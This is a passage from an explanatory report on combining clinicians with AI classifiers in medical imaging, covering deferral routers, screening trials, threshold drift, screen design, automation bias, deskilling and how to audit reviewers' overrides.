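*X* is the information the model has about a case, *Y* is the true category, *h*(*X*) is the classifier's answer and *M* is the human's. The router, *r*, equals 0 when the case stays with the classifier and 1 when it goes to the human. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise, and E averages over all cases. L is therefore the share of cases that the human-classifier team gets wrong. A hospital can add a penalty for the human's time to the second term.

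The best router sends a case to a human whenever the human is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about it. A case on which the classifier is 95% confident should still go to a radiologist if radiologists are right about 98% of similar cases. If the classifier is only 60% confident but radiologists are right about 55% of similar cases, the classifier should decide. A reject option that sends humans only the cases below 90% confidence would route both cases wrongly.

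A developer can build such a router by training the classifier first, then estimating how often the classifier and the human are right and comparing the estimates. Mozannar and Sontag give an example where this fails. The cases fall into two groups, and the human classifies the larger one perfectly. The classifier can only separate categories with a straight line. If it is trained on all the cases, it does badly on both groups. If it is trained together with the router, it can fit the smaller group well because the human handles the larger one. Their method trains the two together by treating "hand over" as one more category that the model can choose.

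A classifier trained this way depends on the people it was trained with. If a department loses its best chest radiologist, the classifier can't simply take over that radiologist's cases, because it never properly learned to read them.

### CoDoC and its successors

*Enhancing diagnostic accuracy of medical AI systems via selective deferral to clinicians* (Dvijotham, Winkens et al., 2023) describes CoDoC, a system developed by researchers at Google that works with a classifier a hospital already has. CoDoC uses the classifier's scores, the clinicians' diagnoses and the true answers from past cases to learn when to rely on the classifier and when to rely on the clinicians. Suppose that radiologists were right more often than the classifier on past mammograms with middling scores, while the classifier was right more often on those with very low scores. CoDoC would then send new mammograms with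 middling scores to radiologists and accept the classifier's answer on those with very low scores.

On past cases from UK breast screening, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than two readers with arbitration, while finding as many cancers. It also reduced the reading clinicians had to do by 66%. The researchers used only 40 cases to adapt it to a new population. Forty ordinary mammograms usually contain no cancer, so a clinic would have to choose the 40 cases deliberately.

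These calculations used old data and relied on the assumption that radiologists would give the same answers if software chose which cases they saw. Google DeepMind (2023) called the medical setting "hypothetical". In Google's later work in the NHS, Kelly and colleagues instead tested its mammography classifier as an independent second reader, which leaves a human reading every case.

Other groups have continued with routing. In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) say that researchers usually simulate the human's answers. They used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without a model's help, and gave the router a third choice, a radiologist who sees the model's output. They repeated the test on two larger collections, where they had to simulate the model and the assisted radiologists.

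| Accuracy | Real readings | CheXpert (partly simulated) | VinDr-CXR (partly simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.0% | 91.0% | 93.3% |
| Radiologist alone | 91.9% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Radiologist with AI | 92.3% | 90.1% | 93.9% |
| Router with two choices | 92.0% | 95.0% | 95.3% |
| Router with three choices | 97.5% | 98.8% | 96.9% |

On the real readings, the router with two choices did no better than the AI alone. Adding the third choice raised accuracy to 97.5%, with radiologists handling 38.2% of cases. The best router did just as well when given only the condition in question, without the image, so a fixed list of who assesses which condition might have been enough.

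The improvement is surprisingly large, because three options that are each right about 92% of the time can reach 97.5% under such a list only if their strengths differ sharply between conditions. Yet choosing between the AI and an unaided radiologist did not improve accuracy. Sun and colleagues suspect that their router overfitted a fairly small dataset. They also merged up to ten radiologists' answers into one average reader. Hospitals work with individual radiologists, so the result needs repeating with them before anyone relies on it.

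Some newer systems also choose which expert sees a case. *MPD²-Router* (2026) describes one for glaucoma that estimates whether a human should see the case and then selects from the experts available. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds*, argue that a rule should also cover what the human is shown, because that changes the human's answer. Their method decides whether to ask a person, what to show them and how to combine their answer with the AI's. It can also adjust to changes in the cost of a specialist's time without retraining, so a department could send fewer cases to its specialists on a busy night.

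### Automating the confident cases

If people give good advice too little weight, as the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment did, showing them a confident prediction wastes part of its value, and it may be better to act on the prediction directly. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this idea in a fact-checking experiment with members of the public, which involved no medical images.

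In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements were true or false. They could search the web and saw GPT-4o's calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true. For each probability *x*, the researchers measured V(*x*), the share of statements that participants judged correctly. Someone who always followed the AI would be right with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.

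Participants did worse than they would have by following the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and better when it was in between. At an estimate of 50%, where following the AI would be right half the time, they were right 62% of the time. The best policy was therefore to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people, who would also see the AI's estimate.

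| Policy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's estimate | 67.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| People decide everything with the AI's estimate | 73.5% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.8% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest with its estimate | 75.1% |

A second experiment with new participants tested all of these except full automation, and the results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. The last two rows differ by only 0.3 points. Once the AI has handled the confident cases, AI assistance on the remaining ones adds almost nothing, because an estimate near 50% gives people little information.

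Participants did badly on the confident cases mainly because they trusted their own judgement too much. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. They also made less effort, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when its estimate was 50%.

The case for human involvement weakens as models improve. In an August 2026 revision, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol. The best policy still sent some statements to people, but it was negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

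A screening service can't copy the cut-offs, because the experiment counted both kinds of error equally. Under its rule, the AI would send nearly every flagged woman home. The participants also learned the right answer after each statement, but screening radiologists don't get this feedback after each scan. The method is more useful than the cut-offs, because a hospital could measure V(*x*) with its own radiologists, give missed cancers more weight than false alarms, and automate only the cases where its radiologists would do more harm than the classifier.

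### When the software withholds its output

Selective prediction means withholding a model's output when it is likely to be unreliable. Most evaluations assume that a clinician who gets no output will decide as they would without the software. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 hospital clinicians.

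Each clinician was given nine written cases of patients with sudden trouble breathing, each with a chest X-ray. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a patient could have several of them or none. Clinicians handled the first three cases without AI. For the other six, a model gave each cause a score from 0 to 100. About half of the clinicians saw every score. The others saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the unreliable ones.

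The researchers knew the right answers, so they could withhold every wrong score. To imitate an imperfect system, they also withheld some correct scores, which made up about 11% of all those withheld. The table covers only the conditions with unreliable scores.

| | No AI | Unreliable scores shown | Unreliable scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unnecessary treatment, among patients without the condition | 40% | 55% | 41% |
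| Missed treatment, among patients with the condition | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores restored some of the accuracy lost to wrong advice and removed almost all the extra unnecessary treatment. It did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed about as common as when clinicians saw the wrong scores, well above the 31% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients. Wrong scores would also be harder to identify in a real system.

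The clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a withheld score did not mean the condition was present or absent, but many seem to have taken it as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition. People are used to alarms, which stay quiet unless something is wrong. The visible scores may have added to the effect. If the screen shows a high score for pneumonia and no score for heart failure, the clinician already has an explanation for the patient's breathlessness and may stop looking for a second one.

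Experience with decision-support software may help. Compared with no AI, missed treatment rose by two percentage points among clinicians who had used such software before and by 13 points among those who hadn't. But the experienced group also included more physicians and older clinicians, and the study was too small to separate the effects of experience, profession, and age.

In screening, radiologists could be wrong to treat a missing output as reassurance. Suppose 600 of 100,000 women have cancer. The software clears 60,000 women, 12 of whom have it, and leaves the other 40,000 to radiologists without comment. About 1.5% of those 40,000 have cancer, compared with 0.6% of the whole group, so a woman without a verdict is more likely than average to have cancer. The display could tell the radiologist this. In the fact-checking experiment, participants who didn't see the AI's estimates learned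 instead that 57% of the statements left to them were true.

### One reader or two?

The best evidence on routing in practice comes from MASAI, the Swedish randomized trial discussed earlier. The software scored each mammogram in the AI group from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram.

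*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the AI group's mammograms went to a single reader and that the reading workload fell by 44.3%. These figures are consistent, since one reading for 90% of women and two for the other 10% averages 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, a reduction of about 45%.

Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

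| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the data are consistent with a rate between 35% lower and 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial met its goal. The result supports the claim that screening programs can drop the second reader for most women without a large rise in missed cancers.

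The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. Based on the published figures, screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the control group, a difference of 76, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other extra cancers may be ones that doctors would otherwise have found at a later screen, when they might have been harder to treat, or ones that would never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up isn't enough to distinguish them.

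In MASAI, the software both chose the number of readers and helped the radiologists find suspicious areas, so the trial can't show how much each role contributed. Every woman still had at least one radiologist look at her images.

### Images that no radiologist reads

A trial of 31,301 women in Spain went further than the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, in which images that the AI tagged "normal" were still left for radiologists to read. Under the Spanish trial's AI strategy, images that the Transpara software rated as low risk counted as normal without a human reading, and two radiologists read the others with the software's help. Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in Nature Medicine in March 2026, and Allegretto describes them in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*.

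| | Two readers without AI | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Reading workload | 100% | 36.4% |

Cancer detection and recalls both rose by about 15%. In this group, that means roughly 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls, or about six extra false alarms for each extra cancer. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the extra detections outweigh the extra false alarms. The increases came from ordinary mammograms. Both rates were stable for women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional mammogram.

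Leaving images unread can't itself find more cancers, so the gain must come from the images that radiologists did read. The software's marks probably helped. Cancer was also more common among the images they read, with about 20 detected cases per 1,000 instead of about six, which may have weakened the low-prevalence effect described earlier.

Every examination in the trial went through both strategies, according to ScreenPoint Medical's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, a page from the software's maker, so two radiologists read even the low-risk images that the software would have cleared alone. This was a sensible precaution, and it lets researchers count the cancers that radiologists found among those images. The strategy would have cut workload by 63.6%, but the trial itself required more reading than usual.

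Each further cut in the number of images radiologists read can miss more cancers than the last. AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* describes an older simulation in which radiologists would have missed none of the cancers found at screening if they had skipped the lowest-scoring 60% of mammograms. Skipping 70% would have missed 0.3% of those cancers, and skipping 80% would have missed 2.6%. In a group of 100,000 women with 600 such cancers, going from 60% to 70% would miss about two cancers, and going from 70% to 80% would miss about 14 more. Each step would save radiologists from reading 10,000 images. With the same weighting of misses, the second step is worthwhile only if reading one image is at least as bad as 0.07 of a false alarm, nearly eight times the figure for the first step.

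*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* modelled a system in which the AI replaces the second reader for some women, and found a similar trade-off. One version reduced workload by 44% but missed one cancer that routine screening had found. A more cautious version reduced it by 37% and missed no such cancers.

### Mistakes made with confidence

A classifier can give a very low score to an image with an obvious tumour, for example because its training data included few tumours of that kind. A radiologist might see the tumour at once, but a rule that sends radiologists only the cases the classifier is unsure about would not send them this one. Mathur, McNally and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, present examples of cancers that Transpara missed, though a missed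 cancer doesn't always have a very low score.

Human readers find some cancers that software doesn't. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second reader with Google's classifier, the new pair missed 40 cancers that two humans had found, 35 of them high-risk, but found 231 that the two humans had missed. This result favours using the classifier as the second reader, but a human still read every case. With no human reader, more of the cancers that only humans find would go undetected.

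Learning to defer can help in principle. If past cases show that radiologists are better than the classifier on a certain kind of image, the router can send them those images even when the classifier is confident. But the router needs examples of radiologists' opinions to learn from, and once it is in use, they no longer give opinions on the images the classifier keeps. The hospital then can't tell whether radiologists would have done better on those images.

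A service can check a random sample of the cleared images, as with unflagged vehicle recordings. But if 12 of 60,000 cleared women have cancer, radiologists would find at most one cancer per 5,000 images. To notice reliably that the rate had doubled, they would have to read tens of thousands of images, which would use up much of the time the rule was meant to save. Checking only images just below the cut-off takes less time, but it misses the classifier's most confident mistakes, which are furthest from the cut-off. A second classifier from another developer might catch some of these if it doesn't fail on the same images.

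None of these routing studies used vehicle data, but routing by uncertainty has the same weakness in robotaxis. A car that requests help only when its software is uncertain gets none when the software is confident and wrong. The Cruise car in San Francisco moved off without waiting for a human response.

### A threshold that no longer fitted

A routing rule can also fail because the scores change. Kelly and colleagues set the thresholds for Google's classifier on mammograms from about 2016, then ran it from late 2023 at 12 sites in two London screening services. The results didn't affect anyone's care. The table shows recall rates before and after the reset mentioned earlier, which aimed to bring the classifier's recall rate within two percentage points of the first human reader's.

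| | Classifier's recall rate | First reader's recall rate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 7.5 |
| Service 1, new threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 2.0 |
| Service 2, original threshold | 12.3% | 5.3% | 7.0 |
| Service 2, new threshold | 10.0% | 4.7% | 5.3 |

With the original thresholds, the classifier flagged about 440 of the first 3,678 women, while the first readers flagged about 175. Resetting the thresholds brought one service just within the target but left the other far outside it.

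The classifier was as good as before at ranking breasts with cancer above those without, but its scores had shifted relative to the threshold. Newer mammography machines were one likely reason. In the older data, the classifier had already flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model, compared with 6.3% on an older one. Human readers had also become more selective over the years, especially at the second service, which widened the gap. The mix of women varied from week to week, so two weeks of data were an unreliable basis for a new threshold.

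This error was easy to notice because it produced too many flags. A shift in the other direction would be much harder to detect if low-scoring images went unread. Suppose a service leaves 60% of its mammograms unread and then buys machines whose images score slightly lower. The unread share might rise to 70%. Radiologists would have less to do, recalls might fall, and nothing would look wrong until interval cancers appeared over the next few years.

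Counting cancers is too slow a way to detect a problem. The two services found 73 cancers during the whole London study, enough to measure a sensitivity of 90% only to within about seven percentage points. A service can instead track the share of images left unread each week, separately for each type of machine. When a new machine arrives or the supplier updates the software, radiologists can go back to reading every image until the service has enough scores to set the threshold again.

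## Which features of the screen, the workflow and the training change override decisions?

A hospital has to decide when the classifier's output appears, what it looks like and how easily the reviewer can reject it. Researchers have tested several of these choices on clinicians, mostly in small experiments with deliberately planted errors. They have done very little comparable work on people who review vehicle incidents.

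### Reading before the output appears

Readers who form an opinion before seeing the classifier's output can compare the two, while those who see the output first may look only for signs that support it. But people tend to defend an opinion once they have recorded it, so reading the case first could make them reject good advice.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. Eleven saw a model's output with the image. The other eight gave a provisional answer before seeing the output and could then revise it. The reference standard was the majority view of 10 to 13 radiologists who had labelled the images earlier. The two accuracy rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree.

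| | Output shown with the image | Output shown after a first answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged findings that the radiologist also reported | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the model was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the model was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | About 190 seconds | About 190 seconds |

Answering before seeing the model's output raised radiologists' scores by four points when the model was wrong and lowered them by two when it was right. If all errors matter equally, showing the output immediately is better as long as the model is wrong on fewer than a third of findings, and this model was wrong on about 6%. With so few radiologists, though, the differences could easily be due to chance.

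The radiologists who answered first made little use of the model. They changed only 70 of 10,560 answers, and about 5% of those that disagreed with it. Rosbach and colleagues found that their pathology experts were also reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the suggestions were correct. In the veterinary study, those who answered first were also less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the model. A service that has reviewers answer first should therefore decide in advance which disagreements go to a second person.

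A 2026 experiment led by Pesapane found that reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's suggestion gave almost no protection against wrong suggestions. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS ratings, 30% of which the researchers had shifted by one category. When the suggestion came first, the radiologists followed the wrong rating in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When it came second, they changed a correct rating to the wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%). Moving one step along a scale is probably easier than changing a "no" to a "yes", which may be why these radiologists revised their answers much more often than the veterinary radiologists did.

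The order of opinions made little difference in a trial outside imaging either. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians with a customized version of GPT-4. Accuracy was 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave a second opinion, compared with 75% when clinicians used conventional resources.

Reading a case before seeing the AI's output can also take longer. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025) asked eight professionals to mark brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings. The professionals counted more accurately when they used the AI only to check their finished work, but they worked faster when they used it from the start, and most preferred that.

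A less demanding option is to interrupt reviewers only when a disagreement looks serious. In the German screening study, an alert appeared after a radiologist read an image as clear if the software had classed it as highly suspicious. The software classed only about 1.5% of the mammograms that way, so alerts were rare.

### A label, a box or a score

A bare label such as "abnormal" gives the reviewer nothing to check. A box shows where to look, and a score shows how strongly the model's output points to disease.

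In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) compared a label alone with a label and a box. They analysed the answers of five radiologists who read the same 90 chest X-rays, half of which showed lung cancer, in four sessions at least a month apart. The researchers invented the AI results and made 12 of them wrong.

| | No AI | Label only | Label and box |
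|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers, when the AI wrongly reported "normal" | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Unneeded follow-up, when the AI wrongly reported "abnormal" | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Radiologists missed fewer cancers in the session with boxes, even though the images in the missed-cancer row had none, because the system drew a box only when it reported an abnormality. The researchers suggest that boxes on other images saved effort, leaving radiologists more attention for the unmarked ones. Practice could also explain the improvement, since the session with boxes always came last. The row covers only four images and five radiologists, so the improvement amounts to two or three readings. The smaller difference in unneeded follow-up could be due to chance.

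A flag may draw reviewers' attention even when the score beside it shows that the flag is weak. In the experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, all the radiologists saw the model's confidence as a percentage, with a red triangle at 60% or more. Radiologists who saw the output with the image reported 20% of the findings that scored just below 60% and 48% of those just above. For radiologists who had answered before seeing any output, the figures were 25% and 40%. Some rise is natural because higher-scoring findings are more often real. The steeper rise in the first group suggests that the triangle added roughly 13 percentage points, even though a finding at 61% is hardly different from one at 59%.

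Scores can also change what a reviewer does about an image without changing how they read it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. They changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate in 19.4% of the cases they placed in the correct BI-RADS category. A hospital that checked only the categories would miss these errors.

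An AI can influence clinicians' decisions just by listing options to consider. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes an experiment on treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which some clinicians saw an AI's list of plans to consider. When the listed plans were poor, the share of clinicians who chose one rose from 1.8% to 17.8%. When they were good, it rose from 29.7% to 57.2%. A list of plans to avoid had much less effect.

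### Do explanations expose a wrong output?

In imaging, an explanation is often a heatmap colouring the areas that most influenced the model. If the model relied on something irrelevant, such as a patch of healthy tissue, the reader should be able to see this and override the model.

The best-known test of this idea, published in *JAMA* in 2023, found little benefit from explanations. The 457 clinicians in the study diagnosed the causes of acute respiratory failure in written cases, some with predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports that biased predictions lowered accuracy by 9.1 to 11.3 percentage points. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports a loss of 9.1 points with explanations, so explanations reduced the loss by about two points at most.

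Heatmaps may be too inaccurate to reveal a classifier's errors. The radiology review cites a study of chest X-rays in which some heatmap methods scored 0.024 to 0.16 at locating disease, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A reader who often sees misplaced heatmaps beside correct diagnoses has little reason to treat the next misplaced one as a warning.

More recent results are mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, though the second increase could be due to chance. The review rated only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

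Pesapane's experiment is the most encouraging. Heatmaps roughly halved the rate at which radiologists followed wrong suggestions, from 36% to 18% when the suggestion came first and from 34% to 17% when it came second. But the radiologists had read the same mammograms twice before the heatmap sessions, so they might have grown more sceptical of the AI or better at the task. A stronger test would give half the radiologists the heatmaps first.

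Kraft and colleagues found that when scorers used the AI to check their own work, showing its confidence and the signals behind each detection improved their performance by about 30% compared with unexplained output. However, scoring took longer, and only eight people took part.

Written explanations can make wrong advice more convincing. In an August 2026 study in *Radiology*, better rationales from large language models led readers of chest images to accept more correct suggestions, but may also have led them to rely too much on incorrect ones. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that expertise may protect against this overreliance. An explanation probably helps most when the reader can check it against the image. Kraft and colleagues summarize an experiment in which radiologists did better with explanations based on features of the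 image in front of them than with those based on typical examples.

### How many marks should the screen show?

A lower threshold adds marks, and readers in the eye-tracking experiment took nine seconds longer on mammograms with four or more marks than on those with none.

False marks also mislead some readers more than others. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who looked for bulges in the arteries of the brain. On scans with a false mark, the number of "unremarkable" ratings from inexperienced readers fell from 19 of 30 without AI to seven with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. With three readers in each group, the pattern is only suggestive, but it fits the results on mammograms.

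During a colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, endoscopists can immediately remove a growth that the AI marks. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* reports that AI lengthened the inspection by only nine seconds but led to 39% more removals of hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. These unnecessary removals matter much more than the delay.

The benefit of extra marks can disappear if readers start to dismiss them. Suppose a lower threshold raises the number of cancers marked from 73 to 76 out of 80, but readers tired of false alarms accept only 91% of correct marks, down from 95%. They would act on about 69 marked cancers at either threshold. The women screened would gain almost nothing, even though a test of the classifier alone would show an improvement.

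The best threshold may also depend on who is reading. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, a study of photographs of the back of the eye, suggests pairing a more sensitive AI with readers who rarely report disease, but did not test this. A department could also set thresholds by type of finding. Many of the NHS arbitrators complained about marks on calcium deposits, and a higher threshold for those alone would remove some marks without affecting marks on lumps. Some deposits are early signs of cancer, however, so the department would have to check whether any of the removed marks were on cancers.

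### Making people stop and think

A hospital can add a small obstacle before a decision to make reviewers think when they would otherwise accept or reject the classifier's output automatically. The obstacle might be a delay, a required reason or a second opinion.

Fogliato and colleagues summarize earlier experiments in which people saw the AI's output only on request or after a wait. The participants relied less on the AI and made better decisions, but took longer. Most such experiments used members of the public, and a delay might mainly irritate a radiologist with a hundred images to read.

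Requiring a reason for every override could easily backfire, because it makes disagreeing with the model more work than deferring to it. An experiment by Bernstein and colleagues suggests that readers may also agree with the AI more when a record will show their disagreement. In one session, the radiologists believed that the AI's result would stay in the patient's file, and in another that the hospital would delete it. When the AI wrongly reported an abnormality, they recommended follow-up in 86.0% of cases if they thought the result would be kept and 80.5% if they thought it would be deleted, a difference of about two readings out of 40.

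*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) proposes that clinicians should also have to explicitly confirm each AI recommendation they accept, and that screens should make it easy to disagree. This would remove the imbalance, but Gitau offers no experiment to support the proposal.

Typing a reason for each override also takes time. With the mammography classifier described earlier, readers would correctly dismiss about 580 false flags for every 10,000 women. If each reason took 15 seconds to type, typing them all would take about 2.4 hours. A short menu with options such as "unchanged since earlier images" and "biopsy clip" would be much faster, and the answers would be easier to analyse.

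People also get used to interruptions. According to Knowable Magazine, physicians override older, rule-based warnings, such as those about drug interactions, about half the time. Many of those overrides may be correct, but when a warning is often wrong, people learn to dismiss it without reading it. Interruptions are therefore best kept for rare decisions with serious consequences.

A second opinion takes a colleague's time and is most useful if the colleague doesn't know what the first reader and the model concluded. In the experiment by Sossavi and colleagues, second readers who could see the first reader's marks found fewer than two in five of the missed cancers. A hospital could limit this extra work by asking for a blind second reading only when a reader dismisses one of the model's highest scores.

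### Do reviewers lose the skill they need to override?

A reviewer can correct a missed finding only if they can see it without help. If routine use of AI weakens that ability, overrides will become less reliable.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps, and afterwards they did some colonoscopies with it and some without. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had done more than 2,000 procedures.

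Before the tool arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%). The drop of six percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the data are consistent with a drop of anywhere from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

The study can't show that AI caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the two groups of patients differed and that it is unclear whether the later patients who had a colonoscopy without AI were selected at random. If endoscopists chose certain patients for AI, the remaining patients would not be comparable with the earlier group. The study also didn't report how long endoscopists spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that season or other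 changes over time could have contributed.

The fall is harder to dismiss because the share of women dropped from 62% to 55% between the groups. Men are more likely to have adenomas, so the rate should have risen slightly. But endoscopists found about as many advanced adenomas per patient as before, and eight cancers compared with six, so the lost findings may mostly have been less urgent.

A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill in endoscopists after a period with AI (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after that period. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

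| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced endoscopists performed no better or worse than before. Some of them did very few procedures in the last phase, which began on average well over a year after they joined the study. Ordinary learning during that time could have hidden a loss of skill. This is less likely for the experienced group, whose results hardly changed.

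Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ because they measured endoscopists at different stages of AI use. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI in some procedures, while the Norwegians had stopped. If both results are right, AI may weaken the habit of searching rather than the ability, and the habit may return once the tool is gone. This would reassure a hospital planning for a software failure, but it wouldn't help a reviewer who uses the tool every day and has to spot what it misses.

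### Training against automation bias

Training could teach reviewers where a model fails, let them practise on its mistakes and show them the outcomes of their own overrides. There is little evidence for any of these methods. Pesapane's team recommends training on common failures and teaching based on disagreements with the AI, but its experiment tested neither. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* states that direct evidence on many of the biases it covers is limited in breast imaging.

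Familiarity with a model isn't enough to make reviewers give its output the right weight. The radiologists in the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues saw 50 examples of the model's output and still relied on it too little.

A warning can also do more harm than good if it makes reviewers distrust the model's correct outputs as well as its errors. Suppose a model gives 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong. Before training that includes the warning, reviewers override 60% of the wrong outputs and 5% of the right ones. Afterwards, they override 70% and 10%. They correct ten more errors but also override 45 more right outputs. Researchers who tested reviewers only on the model's mistakes would miss this harm and conclude that the training had worked.

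A good test would therefore measure how people respond to both right and wrong outputs, on the day of the course and some months later, and how they perform without the model. *Tool and Tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on lung cancer diagnosis that varied whether 336 medical students had AI during training, during practice or both. This design is useful because it distinguishes what students learn from the AI from the help it gives them while they are using it.

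Trainees have the most to lose because they may never learn to read scans unaided. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* notes that when software moves urgent scans to the top of the list, the alert reveals the answer before a trainee has looked. Departments could hide the output from trainees until they have recorded their own reading. Reading first gives them valuable practice even when it doesn't improve the diagnosis.

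### How to tell whether reviewers override well

As with the blood-clot tool, a low override rate could reflect good judgement or blind acceptance. The table shows three hypothetical reviewers who each see 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong outputs overridden | Right outputs overridden | Override rate | Errors that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 90 | 10 | 10% | 20 |
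| Overrides at random | 10 | 90 | 10% | 180 |
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100 |

The first two reviewers have the same override rate, but one leaves nine times as many errors as the other. The reviewer who never overrides ranks between them.

Hospitals can start by counting separately how often reviewers reject a flag and how often they report something the model didn't flag, because a single total could hide a reviewer who dismisses flags too readily and also trusts unmarked images too much. Logs can include much more detail. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recorded when alerts arrived, whether and for how long radiologists moved the cursor over the prediction, and how long they took to draft and sign the report. They also compared disagreement rates by time of day. A sudden drop in overrides on night shifts would be worth investigating, though it wouldn't show which decisions were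 wrong.

Logs should also record the reviewer's opinion before the AI output appears, at least for a random sample of cases. If reviewers answered first on one case in 20, the service could count how often they then changed a right answer to a wrong one, or a wrong answer to a right one. Getting these counts may be a better reason to have reviewers answer first than any protection against bias.

Patient outcomes show which overrides were right, but after a reviewer dismisses a flag, the outcome can take years to become clear. A faster method is to insert cases with a known diagnosis into the reviewer's ordinary list, along with the classifier's actual output. Some of these outputs should be right and some wrong, because if all were wrong, a reviewer who overrode everything would get a perfect score.

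The method needs a fair number of cases. If a reviewer overrides 14 of 20 wrong outputs, their true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 85%. If they override 70 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 60% to 80%. A department with 20 readers could give each reader five such cases to learn how the group performs, but five are too few to show which readers need help.
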